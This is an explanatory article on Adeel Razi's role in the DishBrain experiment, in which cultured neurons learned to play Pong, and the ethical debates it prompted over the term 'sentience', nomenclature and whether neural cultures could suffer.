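# Adeel Razi on the Ethics of Computing with Living Neurons and Brain Organoids

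## Razi, Cortical Labs and the neurons that learned Pong

Adeel Razi is a professor of computational neuroscience at Monash University in Melbourne, Australia. Since about 2019 he has worked with Cortical Labs, a Melbourne start-up that builds computers containing living brain cells. Their best-known joint work is DishBrain, a 2022 research system in which neurons on a chip controlled the paddle in a simplified version of the arcade game Pong. Scientists and ethicists have since argued about what to call such cells, whether they could ever suffer, and what oversight the work needs. Razi has taken part mostly as one signatory among many. Much of the debate depends on what the Pong experiment found.

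Razi came to neuroscience from electrical engineering. He told Steinkamp in *A Conversation with Dr. Adeel Razi* that he earned a doctorate in wireless systems and spent six months developing Wi-Fi chips at Broadcom, then left industry to study the brain. He found a post at University College London with Karl Friston, who developed the free energy principle, the theory behind DishBrain. According to Monash University, Razi's laboratory works mostly on other topics, such as modelling how brain regions influence one another and how psychedelic drugs affect them.

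When Do (2023) interviewed him for CIFAR, a Canadian research charity, Razi described his part in DishBrain as academic leadership, computational expertise and a theoretical framework. Hardy (2023), in *One giant leap for biological engineering*, calls him the project lead. The 2022 paper gives a more modest picture: Razi is ninth of its ten authors, and the lead contact is Brett Kagan, Cortical Labs' chief scientific officer. (Hardy may have had a follow-up project in mind, since Razi is chief investigator of one at Monash.)

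### The cells and the chip

For *In vitro neurons learn and exhibit sentience*, Kagan, Kitchen and colleagues (2022) grew neural cultures, which are sets of living neurons in a dish, from mouse and human cells. The mouse neurons came from the cortex of embryos. The human neurons came from induced pluripotent stem cells, which are ordinary body cells that researchers have reprogrammed so that they can become almost any tissue. The team used stem cells made from the skin of newborn donors, so the human neurons did not come from anyone's brain. One of the two methods for growing the human neurons also mixed in human astrocytes, a type of support cell, which the team bought from a supplier. Mouse cultures were active enough to use after about 10 days, while human cultures needed about 80 days under the main growing method.

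Each culture, of roughly 800,000 to a million cells, sat on a chip with about 26,000 tiny electrodes on its surface, called a multielectrode array. An electrode can detect the small voltage change when a nearby neuron fires (a "spike"), and it can also send a pulse into the tissue. The system recorded from 1,024 of the electrodes, 20,000 times a second, and used only eight to send information in.

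The cells lay in a single flat layer, unlike those in brain organoids, which are small three-dimensional structures of neural tissue that researchers grow from stem cells to model parts of a developing brain. DishBrain often comes up in discussions of organoids, and the two get mixed up even in the technical literature. *Neuroengineering Frontiers*, a 2025 review, presents DishBrain as a demonstration of "organoid-based" behaviour. Razi also blurred the distinction when he called the system a living model of "(mini)brains" in the interview with Do. Kagan and colleagues stress that the wiring of a flat layer is simple even compared with the brain of a small animal.

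Each kind of tissue has its own research programme, though the two overlap. In *Synthetic Biological Intelligence*, Schottlender, Zhou and colleagues (2026) use the title phrase, or SBI, for living neurons that perform a task in a closed loop with hardware and software, where the cells' activity changes the task and the changed task feeds back to the cells. Organoid intelligence is the attempt to use organoids for learning and computing, and Schottlender and colleagues count it as SBI only where there is such a loop. Such loops now exist with organoids; *Organoid Brain‐Machine‐Interface Devices for Central Nervous System Repair*, a 2026 review, describes cortical organoids that learned a simulated pole-balancing task. But an ethical argument about organoids does not automatically apply to the flat cultures of 2022.

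### Why noise should teach a neuron anything

Neurons in a dish don't get hungry, so the team couldn't train them with food. They got the idea of using unpredictability instead from the free energy principle.

The principle holds that any self-organising system which keeps itself distinct from its surroundings acts so as to keep its sensory input predictable. Write p(o) for the probability that the system's internal model assigns to an input o. The surprise of that input is −ln p(o), so unlikely inputs carry high surprise. Since a system generally can't calculate this directly, the theory has it minimise a stand-in, the free energy F:

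F = −ln p(o) + D

Here D measures how far the system's current estimate of what caused the input is from the best estimate its model allows. D is never negative, so F is never lower than the surprise, and lowering F limits how large the surprise can be. The system can lower F by revising its estimate or by acting on the world to make the input less surprising. Friston and his colleagues use the word "beliefs" for states of the network, without implying conscious thought. In Scientific American's *Human neurons on a chip learned to play Doom*, Kagan describes a world nobody could live in, where a drink can sometimes turns into a chicken and sometimes into a firework when you reach for it.

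This predicts that if a missed ball always brings noise and a returned ball brings a regular signal, the culture should shift towards firing patterns that return the ball, even with no other reward.

Kagan and colleagues, Razi among them, wrote in 2022 that the free energy principle has a testable implication and that DishBrain tested it. In 2025 Razi told Steinkamp that the principle is "a generative lens, rather than a testable hypothesis, per se". The two statements are only just compatible. On the later view, a good Pong score can show that the principle led to a fruitful experiment but can't confirm the principle. The 2022 paper also offers a more ordinary mechanism, in which regular high-frequency pulses strengthen the connections that were just active and random pulses disrupt them. Kagan and colleagues regard this as a way the free energy account might work in tissue, but someone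 could accept the mechanism without accepting that account.

### One round of the game

Each round starts with the ball already moving. The system signals the ball's position to the culture by sending 75-millivolt pulses through the eight input electrodes. The active electrode indicates the ball's height relative to the paddle, and the pulse rate indicates its distance, rising from 4 pulses a second at the far wall to 40 at the paddle.

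The software counts spikes in areas of the chip that the team labelled "motor regions". More activity in one set of regions moves the paddle up, and more in the other moves it down. The game updates every 10 milliseconds. The software rescales activity in each region, because a lopsided culture would otherwise drive the paddle into a corner. It applies no machine learning to the cells' output, so any learning has to happen in the cells.

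If the paddle hits the ball, all eight electrodes pulse together at 100 Hz for 100 milliseconds and play continues. If it misses, the culture receives four seconds of pulses at 5 Hz and double the voltage, at random places and times. After a rest of about four seconds, the ball starts again in a random direction.

### What the cultures did

The main test compared rally length, the average number of hits before a miss, in the first five minutes of play and the following fifteen, over 399 sessions.

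| What moved the paddle | Sessions | Independent samples | Longer rallies over time? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mouse neurons with game input | 101 | 9 cultures | Yes |
| Human neurons with game input | 138 | 11 cultures | Yes |
| Living neurons without any input | 42 | 20 cultures | No |
| Chips with growth medium and no cells | 80 | 6 chips | No |
| Random noise in a simulation | 38 | 3 random seeds | No |

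Only the living cultures that received the game signals improved, and by the later period both the human and mouse cultures had longer rallies than every control group. The human cultures began worse than the empty chips and ended slightly ahead of the mouse cultures. Results on secondary measures were less consistent. For instance, the human cultures' share of long rallies ended up higher than that of the noise simulation but not significantly higher than that of the empty chips. The session count also makes the experiment look slightly larger than it was, since all 239 sessions of play came from 20 cultures.

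A second experiment, of 486 sessions over three days, asked which part of the feedback mattered. It had three conditions:

- In the full-feedback condition, hits and misses brought the signals described above.
- In the silent condition, a miss brought a pause without stimulation and then a random restart.
- In the no-feedback condition, the ball simply bounced off the back wall after a miss and the game carried on.

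Only the cultures with full feedback improved significantly over time. The silent group still did better in the later period than the no-feedback group, which fits the theory, since a random restart is itself somewhat unpredictable. So information about the ball's position doesn't produce learning unless the cells' own activity has consequences. Whether unpredictability caused the learning is less clear, because the signals after misses and hits also differed in voltage, rate and duration, and the silent condition removed the pulse after hits too.

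Kagan and colleagues also measured the entropy of the cultures' firing (roughly, how irregular it was) as a proxy for surprise. Entropy was lower during play than at rest and rose after the random stimulation, as they had predicted. But it rose even higher after silence, although the cells learned less from silence. The researchers call these results supportive but "not conclusive".

The team also reports that improvement within a session did not reliably carry over to later days, and that the cultures seemed to relearn the game each time. Stimulation patterns differed between control conditions, so conclusions about the closed loop are tentative. The team did not randomise the experiments, and investigators knew which condition they were running, although they hid the conditions where possible before the final analysis.

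The paper's claim to be the first to establish goal-directed behaviour of this kind in a dish is too strong. *Dissociated neuronal cultures as model systems for self-organized prediction*, a 2025 review, describes earlier work in which cultured networks steered a simulated animal and learned to keep a simulated aircraft in stable flight. Schottlender and colleagues date the first such closed-loop systems to the early 2000s. DishBrain's advance was mainly technical: it ran a fast loop on a dense chip, used human as well as mouse cells, and included a decent set of controls.

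### The comparison with learning algorithms

Razi also co-authored *Dynamic Network Plasticity and Sample Efficiency in Biological Neural Cultures* (Khajehnejad, Habibollahi and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up that compared the cultures' learning with that of three deep reinforcement learning algorithms, DQN, A2C and PPO. In these algorithms, an artificial neural network learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. The study used 174 sessions with human cells and 110 with mouse cells. A culture played about 69 rallies in a 20-minute session, so the team gave each algorithm 70 and ran it from 150 different random starting points.

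The cultures averaged longer rallies than all three algorithms, and only the cultures lengthened their rallies significantly over the session. This held whether the algorithms received a 40-by-40-pixel image, the positions of ball and paddle, or only the ball's position in a form close to what the cells received. For long rallies, however, A2C also improved with two of the three kinds of input.

The result shows sample efficiency, meaning improvement per game played, but doesn't show that the cells are better at Pong. When Khajehnejad and colleagues let the algorithms train on the image version for tens of thousands of games, all three overtook the cultures. Seventy games is very little training for software of this type, and they say the finding should not surprise anyone. They also acknowledge that they searched only part of the possible settings for each algorithm and studied one tightly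 controlled task over a short time.

The competing algorithms also look weak in other ways. The image version gave them only the difference between two frames, which the authors say noticeably lowered all their scores, and the two simpler versions used networks without hidden layers. Another program, built on the same theory as DishBrain, learned faster than the standard ones, so some of the cultures' advantage may come from how they learn rather than from being alive.

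Khajehnejad and colleagues suggest that cultures, unlike algorithms, arguably need no fine-tuning. Later work that did not involve Razi makes that doubtful. In *Embodied Neurocomputation* (2026), Zhou, Tanneberg and colleagues at Cortical Labs and the Honda Research Institute had 26 cultures steer towards "food" in a small simulated grid. They screened 1,296 combinations of stimulation settings over about 4,000 hours and found 12 that produced consistent learning. Cultures using those settings beat a tuned DQN algorithm given the same number of steps, but finding the settings took a very large search for such a simple task.

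Cortical Labs' 2026 video of neurons playing the shooter Doom is much weaker evidence than the Pong experiment. Scientific American reports that the hybrid of cells and software outperformed the software alone. But Buntz (2026), in *The neurons playing Doom are actually testing a theory of intelligence*, examined the published code and found its developer warning that the conventional decoder tends to determine the actions in place of the neurons. The Pong experiment had no such decoder.

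### Learning and feeling

The 2022 paper called the cultures' behaviour "sentient" in a technical sense, and its use of the word started a separate dispute. In everyday use, "sentient" means able to feel, and the ethical question is whether this kind of learning is any evidence that the cultures can feel.

The comparison with algorithms is a reason to doubt that the cells feel anything when they play. DQN also improves with feedback, and with enough practice it plays better than the cells, yet few people would conclude that it enjoys winning. Kagan, speaking without Razi, made much the same point to Scientific American when he warned against saying that the cells "like" to play. But animals feel with neurons, and a program that matches the cells' score shares none of that biology. Simon Longstaff, who directs the Ethics Centre in Australia, raised the possibility of pain and some form of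 sentience in Hardy's article on Razi's work, and asked, "Do we understand the gradations in these things?" Rally lengths and spike counts can't show whether a culture feels anything, because nobody has established how either would differ if it did.

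## The dispute over calling the neurons sentient

The full title of the 2022 Pong paper is *In vitro neurons learn and exhibit sentience when embodied in a simulated game-world*. In the introduction, Kagan and colleagues, including Razi, define "sentience" as being "responsive to sensory impressions" through adaptive internal processes. In the conclusion, they write that the cells display "intelligent and sentient behavior". The abstract doesn't contain the word, so anyone who read only the title and abstract wouldn't have seen how the paper defines it.

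Most of those readers would have taken "sentience" to mean feeling. The word entered English around 1603 from the Latin for "to feel", according to *The Matter of Non-Avian Reptile Sentience, and Why It "Matters" to Them*, and people still usually use it that way. Many researchers limit it to pleasant or unpleasant experiences, though *Neurobiological emergentism* argues for including every kind of felt experience. *What the functions of consciousness are depends on what one thinks consciousness is* acknowledges that the simplest definition is the ability to respond to stimuli, but says most people who use the word mean more than that.

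The meaning of "sentient" affects whether calling a culture sentient raises concerns about its welfare. If responding to stimuli is enough, then even plants are sentient, a view that *Future challenges for UK regulation of brain organoid research* mentions as one side of the argument over definitions. Sentience in that sense is no reason to worry about a plant's welfare, but if a culture can feel pain, someone has to consider its welfare.

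### A low bar by design

The definition comes from *Sentience and the Origins of Consciousness*, by Friston, Wiese and Hobson (2020), an essay that tries to ground talk about minds in physics. Its central idea is the Markov blanket, a set of states that separates the inside of a system from the outside. Write μ for the internal states, η for the external states and b for the blanket. Then

p(μ, η | b) = p(μ | b) p(η | b)

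Once you know the state of the blanket, you can learn nothing more about the inside by learning more about the outside. The blanket consists of a sensory part, which carries influence inwards, and an active part, which carries influence outwards. In DishBrain, the incoming pulses correspond roughly to the sensory part and the spikes that move the paddle to the active part.

Friston and colleagues call a system sentient if it has any sensory states. They say explicitly that they don't mean it is capable of subjective experience. Kagan and colleagues adopted the definition in 2022 but left that disclaimer out of their introduction.

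This definition is very easy to meet, and even a thermostat seems to qualify. The review *Bayesian theories of consciousness* describes it as sentience "in a weak sense". The definition also makes the experiment unnecessary, since the cultures would have counted as sentient before they played a rally.

Kagan and colleagues make the definition somewhat stricter by requiring adaptive processes. They also say that sentient behaviour requires an intelligent system to learn how the world affects it and how it affects the world, and to infer when to act and what its action will do. The Pong experiment could demonstrate these abilities, but requiring them doesn't bring the technical sense of "sentient" much closer to feeling.

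| Meaning of "sentient" | Neural culture playing Pong | Program that learns Pong |
|---|---|---|
| Has sensory states (Friston and colleagues) | Yes | Apparently yes |
| Responds to sensory input through adaptive internal processes (Kagan and colleagues) | Yes, if it learned | Apparently yes |
| Can feel (ordinary sense) | Unknown | Few people think so |

### Thirty researchers object

Some scientists played down the result when the paper came out in October 2022. The neuroscientist Tara Spires-Jones told the Science Media Centre (2022), which collects expert comments for journalists, that the dishes were "not SciFi style intelligence". She described their behaviour as simple circuit responses, but said these were interesting and scientifically important.

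The main protest came in March 2023, when Balci, Ben Hamed and colleagues published *A response to claims of emergent intelligence and sentience in a dish*, a two-page letter in *Neuron*, the journal that had published the Pong paper. Its 30 signatories argued that the paper's terms misrepresent its findings, and they accused the team of overselling what the work could do for medicine and society. Josepine Fernow, of the Centre for Research Ethics & Bioethics at Uppsala University, summarised their case on The Ethics Blog.

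This came from a worry about how exaggeration spreads. Balci and colleagues argued that journalists tend to work from abstracts and statements of significance, and that scientists then amplify those statements in interviews, which eventually affects how people judge the credibility of science. They cited a 2021 paper on scientific misinformation by Jevin West and Carl Bergstrom, who argue that hype misleads other researchers as well as the public.

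The critics also complained that the paper left out relevant earlier work, and they didn't want misunderstandings to fuel the ethical debate.

### The reply that Razi signed

*Scientific communication and the semantics of sentience* (Kagan, Razi and colleagues, 2023) is a reply published in the same issue. All ten Pong paper authors signed it, with Razi listed second rather than ninth. But it is a joint text with Kagan as lead contact, so it doesn't establish how much of the argument is Razi's own.

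Their main defence is that they meant the word to be "deflationary and principled". The free energy literature already uses "surprise" and "belief" in narrow mathematical senses. "Sentience", they argue, is another everyday word with a modest technical meaning, so they were claiming less than the critics thought. They reject the charge that their usage is unsupported and accuse the critics of equivocation, which is the fallacy of sliding between two senses of a word. (The critics could fairly say the same about the title.)

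The team's account of what it meant is believable. Friston and his co-authors had used the word in this technical sense in 2020, well before anyone complained about the Pong paper, so the team didn't invent that meaning as an excuse.

It is weaker as a defence of what they published. By their own account, Kagan and colleagues added a clear definition of "sentience" to the peer-reviewed version in response to comments on the preprint. But the 2021 preprint already had the same title, so they used the word there before clearly defining it. They also point out that researchers have identified at least 71 definitions of "intelligence" and that their own usage fits many of them. This doesn't help much with "sentience", and a word with that many meanings needs to be defined early.

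They reply to the charge of overselling that they promised no treatments or cures, briefed experienced science reporters and presented the more complex applications as future work. They also say that one of their main motives was to study how drugs and genetic changes affect the behaviour of living neurons. Even if all of that is true, the critics still have a point, because the introduction to the Pong paper also suggests that a general form of synthetic biological intelligence might "theoretically" arrive before artificial general intelligence, which is a lot to suggest on the basis of a paddle game.

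Cortical Labs had also been much less restrained in a 2021 company post, which described "an entirely new mode of being". Milford, Shaw and Starke (2023) quote the post in *Playing Brains*, an ethical analysis of DishBrain, and call it "rather sensationalist", though they add that such material should be read with some scepticism. The post appeared under the company's name, not Razi's, and doesn't prove that the team oversold the 2022 results. But it makes it harder to accept the claim in the reply that the team took care to minimise hype.

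The team also reports a sentiment analysis in which less than 9% of the response to the work was negative. That figure can't settle the dispute, because it doesn't measure whether people understood the work. Someone who wrongly believed that scientists had made a feeling creature in a dish might still have responded positively.

They concede that the introduction didn't cite the earlier studies the critics had identified, and they blame a lack of space. That excuse is weak because the paper also claimed to be the first of its kind.

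They agree with the critics that misunderstandings shouldn't drive the ethical debate. They say they have discussed terms such as "sentience" with independent ethicists, citing a 2022 commentary that Kagan wrote with three co-authors, not including Razi. According to Milford and colleagues, that commentary separates sentience from consciousness and supports the distinction with blindsight, a condition in which people respond to objects they say they can't see. Blindsight is a good reason to distinguish responsiveness from experience, and also to use different names for them.

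### Is a stated definition enough?

One defense of calling the neurons "sentient" is that scientists often redefine ordinary words. In physics, a person holding a heavy box motionless does no "work" on it, and this usage is uncontroversial because the term is defined. A stated definition of "sentient" could be enough for Razi and his colleagues in the same way.

The difference is that people use "sentience" to decide who deserves protection. Salles and Farisco (2024), in *Neuroethics and AI ethics*, trace the DishBrain controversy to this: the word is ambiguous, and people often use it for a form of consciousness that they regard as morally significant. They argue for what they call responsible conceptualization, in which scientists treat the choice of terms as part of doing research responsibly, since those terms shape public attitudes, ethical priorities and even funding. They note that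 others have raised similar objections to "mini brain" as a name for organoids. (Razi used a version of that term for DishBrain too.)

Replacing "sentience" in the title with its definition tests the defence. The neurons then "learn and exhibit responsiveness to sensory impressions", which sounds dull and is redundant, because nothing can learn to hit a ball without responding to signals about where the ball is. In the technical sense, "sentience" adds almost nothing to "learn", so any extra force the title had came from the ordinary sense of the word.

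In another letter, which Fernow summarises on The Ethics Blog, the neuroethicists Karen Rommelfanger, Khara Ramos and Arleen Salles also warn against assuming that a word keeps its technical meaning in settings where it has many other associations. They ask whether scientists can responsibly treat their peers as their only relevant audience. The Pong team was plainly addressing a wider audience, since by its own account it briefed the press, and a definition in the introduction of a journal article does very little to clarify the word for that audience.

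Fernow has a scientific objection of her own. Neuroscience may one day explain what sentience is, but nobody knows how yet, so fixing a narrow technical meaning now may be premature and may get in the way of finding out.

Her colleague Pär Segerdahl, also on The Ethics Blog, asks what makes a technical concept of sentience a concept *of sentience*. If it depends on the ordinary notion, scientists can't dismiss that notion when readers bring it up, and if it doesn't, they are studying something else and calling it sentience.

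This is a problem for the 2023 reply, whose authors call their usage deflationary but also say that it supports collaborations testing theories of consciousness. Friston and his co-authors likewise set subjective experience aside in 2020, then suggested that their simple concept might help explain where consciousness comes from. They could answer Segerdahl that responsiveness is a building block of feeling and that science must start with the simple parts. That is a reasonable research strategy, but it assumes a link between responsiveness and feeling that nobody has established. Until somebody does, a plainer word such as "responsive" would serve the same scientific purpose without suggesting that the cells might be suffering.

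A stated definition is enough for a careful specialist to understand the paper's argument, but the critics are right that it doesn't justify the title. The charge that the team set out to create a media buzz is much harder to support.

### Putting the vocabulary to a vote

In their reply, Kagan, Razi and the others proposed that journals allow glossaries in the short term and that researchers agree on a standard nomenclature in the long term. Ten months later, in January 2024, a larger group submitted a plan for the nomenclature, *Toward a nomenclature consensus for diverse intelligent systems* (Kagan, Mahlis and colleagues, 2024). They were less keen on glossaries, which they said would burden readers too much, especially non-experts. Razi is thirteenth of the 17 authors, who also include the bioethicists Christopher Gyngell and Tamra Lysaght.

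The plan covers living neural systems and software alike. It is a call for collaborators, so it sets out a way of reaching definitions and doesn't yet supply them. Its most useful idea is to have authors say which of two ways they are using a word:

- An *empirical* term refers to something that researchers can measure. "Learning" is the example, since changes in behaviour provide a measure of it.
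- A *nominally qualitative* term refers to a subjective perspective. The example is "phenomenal consciousness", meaning that there is something it is like to be the system, for which Kagan and colleagues say no robust measures exist.

Some words can have both an empirical and a nominally qualitative sense, and "sentience" looks like a clear example. The 2022 usage, responsiveness to stimulation, would be empirical because it can be measured, while sentience as feeling would be nominally qualitative. If the Pong paper had labeled which sense it meant, the dispute might have been shorter or might not have happened at all.

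The line between the two categories is less firm than it appears. The authors admit that nobody can conclusively observe learning with current methods, and that someone might yet develop a measure of phenomenal consciousness. The labels depend on what researchers can measure now, so a word could move from one category to the other. People may also take "not measurable" to mean "not a scientific problem", although the authors call the subjective uses important. The unmeasurable sense matters most for a culture that might be able to feel.

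They also want definitions that don't depend on any particular theory. Under that standard, the 2023 reply's main argument for using "sentience", that it follows the free energy literature, would be weak.

To reach agreement, the group adapts the Delphi method, a way of polling experts in repeated rounds. It would work like this:

1. A large language model, such as GPT-4-Turbo, goes through the existing literature and compiles the definitions in use, along with where they agree and differ.
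2. Collaborators answer a survey with fairly open-ended questions. They are anonymous at this stage, so that nobody defers to a famous name.
3. The organisers sort the answers into categories and send back a summary. Participants reconsider, and the rounds continue until there is "a suitable level of consensus".
4. If agreement fails on a term, a weighted majority vote decides.

The authors want a language model to provide a starting point "unbiased by any single human perspective", but a model trained on many perspectives can still reproduce the most common one. For "sentience", that would probably be the ordinary sense, which would put the Pong team's usage at a disadvantage, at least in the first round. The nomenclature is also meant for artificial systems, so a language model would be drafting definitions that people might later apply to language models.

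The rounds of comment seem more promising. A neuroscientist who uses "sentient" to mean responsive and an ethicist who uses it to mean able to feel might discover that they don't disagree about the cells, and settle on two separate terms without a vote.

If it did come to a vote, the result could depend on how votes are weighted, which the proposal doesn't specify. Suppose 70 neuroscientists and engineers want "sentience" to mean responsiveness and 30 ethicists and philosophers want it to mean feeling. Responsiveness wins if each person gets one vote, but the two camps tie if they get equal weight. The usual complaint about nomenclature guidelines is that a few selected experts wrote them, and the authors hope to avoid it by inviting anyone with a professional interest. But people who sign up for a project on intelligent systems are still a selected group, and the general public, whose understanding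 of the word caused much of the trouble, has no clear place in the process.

Kagan and colleagues also declare that two of them, Kagan and Michael Mahlis, work for Cortical Labs and that Kagan owns shares in it. They direct volunteers to a sign-up page on the company's website. Cortical Labs has since launched the CL1, a computer containing living human neurons, so it has a commercial stake in which words people use for such cells. An independent host would make the result easier to trust, though the company's stake doesn't make the proposal a bad one.

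In 2006 astronomers voted on the meaning of "planet", and Pluto lost its status without changing in any way. Researchers could likewise vote on which word to use for responsiveness and which for feeling, and journals could enforce the choice. But even a fair vote couldn't establish whether a neural culture feels anything, or stop newspaper readers from taking "sentience" in its ordinary sense.

Kagan and colleagues published the proposal in the September 2024 issue of *The Innovation*. The guide itself does not seem to have come out yet. Razi and his colleagues left "sentience" out of the title of their 2025 comparison of the Pong cultures with learning algorithms.

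## Could a neural culture suffer?

Even if researchers agreed on what "sentience" means, they still wouldn't know whether a neural culture can suffer. Two papers from 2023 discuss how they should act without knowing. Kagan, Gyngell and colleagues, in *The technology, opportunities, and challenges of Synthetic Biological Intelligence*, recommend developing the technology while looking for morally important properties. Milford and colleagues, in their ethical analysis of DishBrain, want strict limits until the answer is known.

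Razi wrote neither paper. The first has six authors, including the ethicist Julian Savulescu and only one member of the Pong team, Kagan. Two of the others, Gyngell and Lysaght, signed the nomenclature plan with Razi a few months later, but that doesn't make the first paper evidence of his views. The text Razi signed on this question is a 2024 review of tests for consciousness.

### A framework for steering the technology

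Kagan and colleagues propose three steps:

1. Researchers agree on terms, which is the job of the nomenclature project.
2. They look for objective measures of the properties that matter morally, and consult the public about where the ethical boundaries lie.
3. They use this knowledge to increase the benefits and reduce the risks, through what the authors call anticipatory governance. This means steering a technology as it develops, with foresight and public deliberation, and without early prohibitions.

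For the second step, they warn that learning or pursuing a goal isn't enough to show experience, as blindsight illustrates. A good Pong score therefore would not count as a measure of experience.

These steps are hard to follow in order. Razi and his co-authors want governance to draw on the measures, but they also expect that researchers will probably find the measures only by developing the technology further. Much of the development would therefore happen before anyone knew what to watch for.

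The authors argue for going ahead partly because the work might reduce animal testing. Existing cell tests can show whether a drug changes a neuron's chemistry or firing, but not how it affects information processing, so researchers usually turn to rodents. A culture that performs a task might replace some of those experiments. The authors appeal to the "subsidiarity principle", under which researchers should use the suitable test subject with the lowest moral status. They add that someone still has to check whether the results carry over to patients, and that most current stem cell lines come from people of European ancestry, who may respond to some drugs differently from other people.

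The principle favours cultures over mice only if a culture has a lower moral status, which the second step is supposed to determine. The argument is still a good one for flat cultures, because the evidence that mice suffer is far stronger than any evidence that a layer of cells does, and choosing between them doesn't require certainty. The argument would weaken as cultures became more like brains, but that similarity might also make them better substitutes for animals.

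Kagan and colleagues end the paper by asking what gives a conscious system moral status. They describe a view that moral status depends on "evaluative sophistication", the capacity for a wide range of experiences that feel good or bad, rather than on intelligence. They trace this view to Jeremy Bentham, who asked whether animals can suffer, not whether they can reason. On this view, a culture could match human intelligence and have no moral status, though they add that the architecture needed for such intelligence might also allow richer experiences.

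Putting feeling ahead of intelligence seems right, but it is odd to emphasize the range of feeling, which isn't part of Bentham's question. A creature that could feel only agony would have almost no range, yet it would matter a great deal whether someone switched it on.

### How a missed ball might feel bad

Milford and colleagues try to avoid imposing a theory of consciousness on someone else's experiment. They start from the free energy principle, which the Pong team used to design DishBrain, and ask what follows if one takes it seriously as a guide to feeling. They describe the game's feedback only in general terms, but a missed ball makes the argument easier to follow:

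1. When the paddle misses, the culture receives a burst of unpredictable pulses.
2. According to the free energy principle, the culture changes its activity so as to make its input less surprising. The burst is therefore something it tends to avoid.
3. Mark Solms and Karl Friston link free energy to emotion: rising uncertainty feels bad and falling uncertainty feels good.
4. So if a culture were complex enough to be conscious, a missed ball could feel bad to it.
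5. DishBrain may well be too simple, but a refined version might not be.
6. Suffering matters morally whoever or whatever undergoes it, so researchers should limit this work before they build something that suffers.

The third step comes from Solms and Friston (2018), in *How and Why Consciousness Arises*. They write e for a prediction error, the gap between the input a system receives and the input it predicted, and ω for precision, which is how reliable the system takes its input to be. If the errors follow a bell curve, then, leaving out a constant,

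F = ½(ωe² − ln ω)

When the precision ω correctly reflects the typical size of the errors, the average free energy is −½ ln ω plus a constant, so it rises as precision falls. If the noise after a miss quadruples the variance of the errors, precision falls to a quarter of its old value and average free energy rises by ½ ln 4, or about 0.69. Solms and Friston identify changes in precision with "felt uncertainty". But the 0.69 is an amount of uncertainty, and the formula provides no way to convert it into an amount of pain.

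Milford and colleagues then turn to the philosopher Thomas Metzinger, who has called for a global moratorium on creating artificial systems that might suffer. Metzinger sets four conditions for suffering:

- The system is conscious.
- It has a model of itself as a subject, so that an experience is its own.
- It has preferences, and frustrating them puts it in a state that feels bad.
- It can't step back from that state and treat it as a mere representation.

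They think a sufficiently complex DishBrain might meet all four. Their case for the self-model is weak. Self-models seem to have evolved to help organisms adapt to changing surroundings, and DishBrain adapts, so they find it "not entirely unreasonable" to consider that it might have a rudimentary one. But the learning algorithms that played Pong also adapt, and that is little reason to credit them with a sense of self.

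They conclude that the experiment gives no clear evidence of artificial suffering. A culture has about a million neurons, compared with nearly 100 billion in a human brain. Their worry is about future systems.

### From surprise to feeling

The third step is the most contestable, because the theory that Milford and colleagues borrow is mainly about bodies. Solms and Friston use the example of body temperature, which has to stay between about 36.5°C and 37.5°C. When it rises too far and sweating can't bring it back down, you feel too hot and go somewhere cooler. They hold that feeling arises from monitoring needs like this one, and that perception of the outside world is not conscious in itself. The position of a ball is information about an outside world. Neurons in a dish have no body to keep warm and, as far as anyone knows, nothing like hunger.

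Anatomy gives another reason to doubt that DishBrain could suffer. Solms (2019) argues in *The Hard Problem of Consciousness and the Free Energy Principle* that feeling arises in the upper brainstem, not the cortex. Part of the evidence is that children born with almost no cortex laugh, fuss and prefer particular toys and people, while very small injuries to the brainstem can put a person in a coma. DishBrain, the culture used in the Pong experiment, consists of cortical cells, so if Solms is right, it lacks the part of the brain needed for suffering.

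According to both texts, reducing free energy isn't enough for feeling. Solms and Friston say they don't mean that every system with a Markov blanket has feelings, and Solms points out that the human body regulates blood pressure without any feeling. On their account, an organism that feels must also track its own uncertainty and use it to choose what to do in situations it couldn't have predicted. The Pong experiment didn't test whether the neural culture could do this.

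The Pong data also don't fit the third step well. Silence made the cells' firing more irregular than noise did, so if surprise were displeasure, silence should have been the harsher punishment, yet the cells learned less from it.

Milford and colleagues could answer by citing Solms and Friston, who write that the subjective states of protozoa, which are single-celled organisms, "must entail affect", though they don't claim that protozoa feel as humans do. If a single cell has affect in some minimal sense, it is hard to see why a million neurons couldn't. The theory also concerns what tissue does, so a culture might not need a brainstem if another part of it performed the same function.

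There is still reason to worry about future systems, but this changes which ones to worry about. Milford and colleagues accept that the type and arrangement of neurons matter, yet they rely mostly on the number of cells when they judge DishBrain. If the theory they borrow is right, a much larger sheet of cortical cells might be no closer to suffering, while a small system with needs to regulate and a brainstem-like part could be much closer. Birch (2024), in *When is a brain organoid a sentience candidate?*, reaches a similar view of organoids by a different argument. People generally agree that a brain-dead human is not sentient, and current organoids also lack a functioning brainstem, so scepticism about them is appropriate. But Birch sees "troubling early warning signs" and thinks research may create forms of sentience in the near future.

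It also isn't clear who has to accept the argument. Friston co-wrote both the Pong paper and the 2018 paper on feeling, so it is fair to put the argument to him, but Razi co-wrote only the Pong paper. Someone can use the free energy principle to explain learning without accepting it as a theory of emotion. Razi later described the principle as a lens rather than a testable hypothesis, which is a reason not to infer emotions from it.

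### Why tests for patients may fail in a dish

The answer depends on which theory of consciousness one applies. In *What Is It like to Be a Brain Organoid?*, Montoya and Montoya (2023) compared what four theories imply about the Pong cultures, which they call organoids.

| Theory | What it takes to be conscious | Could the Pong culture qualify? |
|---|---|---|
| Global neuronal workspace | Many brain systems share the same information | No, since it has no long-term memory or system for assigning value |
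| Recurrent processing | Signals loop back and forth between areas of cortex | No, since it has no cortical layers and few such loops |
| Higher-order theories | The system represents its own mental states | Not as these theories stand |
| Integrated information theory | The system integrates information, giving a quantity Φ above zero | Yes |

Montoya and Montoya infer that Φ is above zero from the cells' firing and from their improvement at the game. They don't calculate Φ, and firing alone can't show that it is above zero, because a million neurons could fire without affecting one another and so integrate no information. Even a correct value above zero would only suggest that the culture had some experience, without showing whether it was pleasant or unpleasant.

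Doctors face a related problem with patients who can't speak or move, and a measure called the perturbational complexity index helps. A magnetic pulse disturbs the patient's cortex, electrodes on the scalp record the response, and a computer works out how much the recording can be compressed. A simple, repetitive response compresses well and scores low. People who are awake typically score high because their responses spread widely and differ from place to place.

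Both low and high scores could mislead when the test is used on a neural culture. Milford and colleagues expect DishBrain to score low because it has too few neurons for a widespread, varied response, so the score might reflect little more than size. They also note that infants score differently from adults on this kind of test, so it is unclear how to interpret any score from a culture. Kagan and colleagues worry about high scores because stimulation would raise the index in several kinds of system that nobody could reasonably call conscious. Complexity in a culture's response therefore isn't evidence of experience. Researchers can interpret adults' scores because many of those adults could say whether they had been conscious, which no culture can do.

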